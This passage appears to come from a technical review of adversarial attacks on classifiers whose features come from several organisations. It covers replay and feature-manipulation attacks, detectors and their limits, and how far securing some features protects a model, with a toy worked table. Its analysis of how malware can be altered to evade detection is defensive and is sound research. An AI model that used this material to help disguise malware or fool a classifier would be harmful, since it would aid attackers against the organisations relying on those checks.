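Checks are particularly difficult when the features belong to different organisations. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell dominating inputs made with limited changes from ordinary ones. It scored 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Grouping the numbers produced by the attacker's part of the model worked better, with an accuracy of 60% to 85% on five datasets, where guessing would give 50%. However, to set up this method, the defender needs examples already labelled as attacks and access to those numbers, which encryption normally hides. The attacks in this test were not designed to avoid the detector.

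Qiu and colleagues propose giving each class a fixed centre during training and rejecting any numbers too far from all the centres. They have not tested this. A replay attack would probably pass, since its numbers come from a genuine record that the model confidently assigned to the class the attacker wants.

The check would therefore have to compare the parties. If the bank's numbers support "refuse" and the other company's support "approve", one of them may be lying, but with only two parties the check cannot tell which. Qiu and colleagues connect this with the Byzantine generals problem, a classic puzzle about reaching agreement when some participants send false messages. In its standard form, agreement is possible only if there are more than three times as many participants as traitors. One traitor therefore requires at least four participants, who might still agree on the wrong answer.

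Rejecting every case in which the parties disagree also reduces accuracy, although none of these experiments measured the loss. Organisations pool their features because each has information the others lack, so honest parties will sometimes disagree, and those are the cases in which pooling helps most.

### Does a smaller controllable set protect the model?

A defender can also prevent the attacker from controlling some features. Cryptographic signatures can stop outsiders from altering a sensor's readings on the way to the classifier. They don't help if the sensor's owner is dishonest, because the owner can sign false readings. The defender then needs a separate measurement from someone else. Suciu and colleagues suggest drawing features from uncorrelated sources, so that controlling one source gives the attacker limited leverage.

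People disagree about how much it helps to reduce the number of features an attacker can control. The drop from 63% to 5% in the data-breach experiment suggests real protection. But Godfrey and colleagues found that attackers with fewer features can compensate with larger changes, and in Qiu and colleagues' work, an attacker who had interfered with training needed only 10% of the features. These two results suggest that controlling fewer features makes attacks harder but does not prevent them.

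If the features outside the attacker's control form a sufficient set, meaning their values fix the decision whatever values the other features take, the attacker cannot change the decision. Otherwise an attack exists, and limiting which features the attacker controls only makes it harder to find or carry out.

The toy classifier shows both effects. Suppose that the defender secures some features and the attacker controls all the rest. The table gives the result for the 36 inputs it calls malicious:

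| Secured features | Malicious inputs the attacker can't disguise |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 36 |
| 1 | 0 of 36 |
| 1 and 2 | 16 of 36 |
| 1 to 3 | 24 of 36 |
| 1 to 4 | 28 of 36 |
| 1 to 5 | 32 of 36 |
| All six | 36 of 36 |

Securing feature 1, by far the most important, protects no input, because the attacker can set the other five features to 0, which makes the score 5 − 5.5 = −0.5. It does make the attack harder, since changing the decision on the all-ones input now takes five changes instead of two. Securing feature 2 as well protects every input in which both features equal 1, but none of the other 20.

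Securing features doesn't reduce accuracy, because the classifier stays the same. The attacker's best response is to choose a different input. Protecting 16 of 36 inputs may not stop an attacker with many malicious files, who can send one of the 20 whose classification the secured features don't determine. None of the four studies tested authenticated features against such an attacker.

A better classifier can improve on these numbers only to a limited extent. Demontis and colleagues found that after enough changes, an attack that imitates harmless apps gives malware nearly the same features as those apps, and no learning algorithm can then separate the two. They attribute this limit to the choice of features rather than to the classifier.

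The same reasoning gives a limit for secured features. Suppose a harmful input and a harmless one have the same secured values, and the attacker can set everything else without making the attack useless. The attacker can turn the harmful input into a copy of the harmless one. Identical inputs get the same decision, so the classifier must either miss the attack or reject the harmless input. A classifier that catches every attack of this kind can therefore be no more accurate than one that sees only the secured features. The remaining features can still improve accuracy when nobody is attacking, but only if the classifier misses some of these attacks.

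The defender should first measure how well the secured features work by themselves. If they separate the classes well, taking the other features away from the attacker, or ignoring them, gives real protection. If they separate the classes badly, the defender can still make attacks harder by forcing more changes, and this may help a lot. Each change to a piece of malware risks breaking it. If every change had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the malware would still work 81% of the time after two changes but only 21% of the time after 15. Malware authors can test their files and try again, so the extra changes mostly take them more time, but a loan applicant who gets one attempt can't do this.
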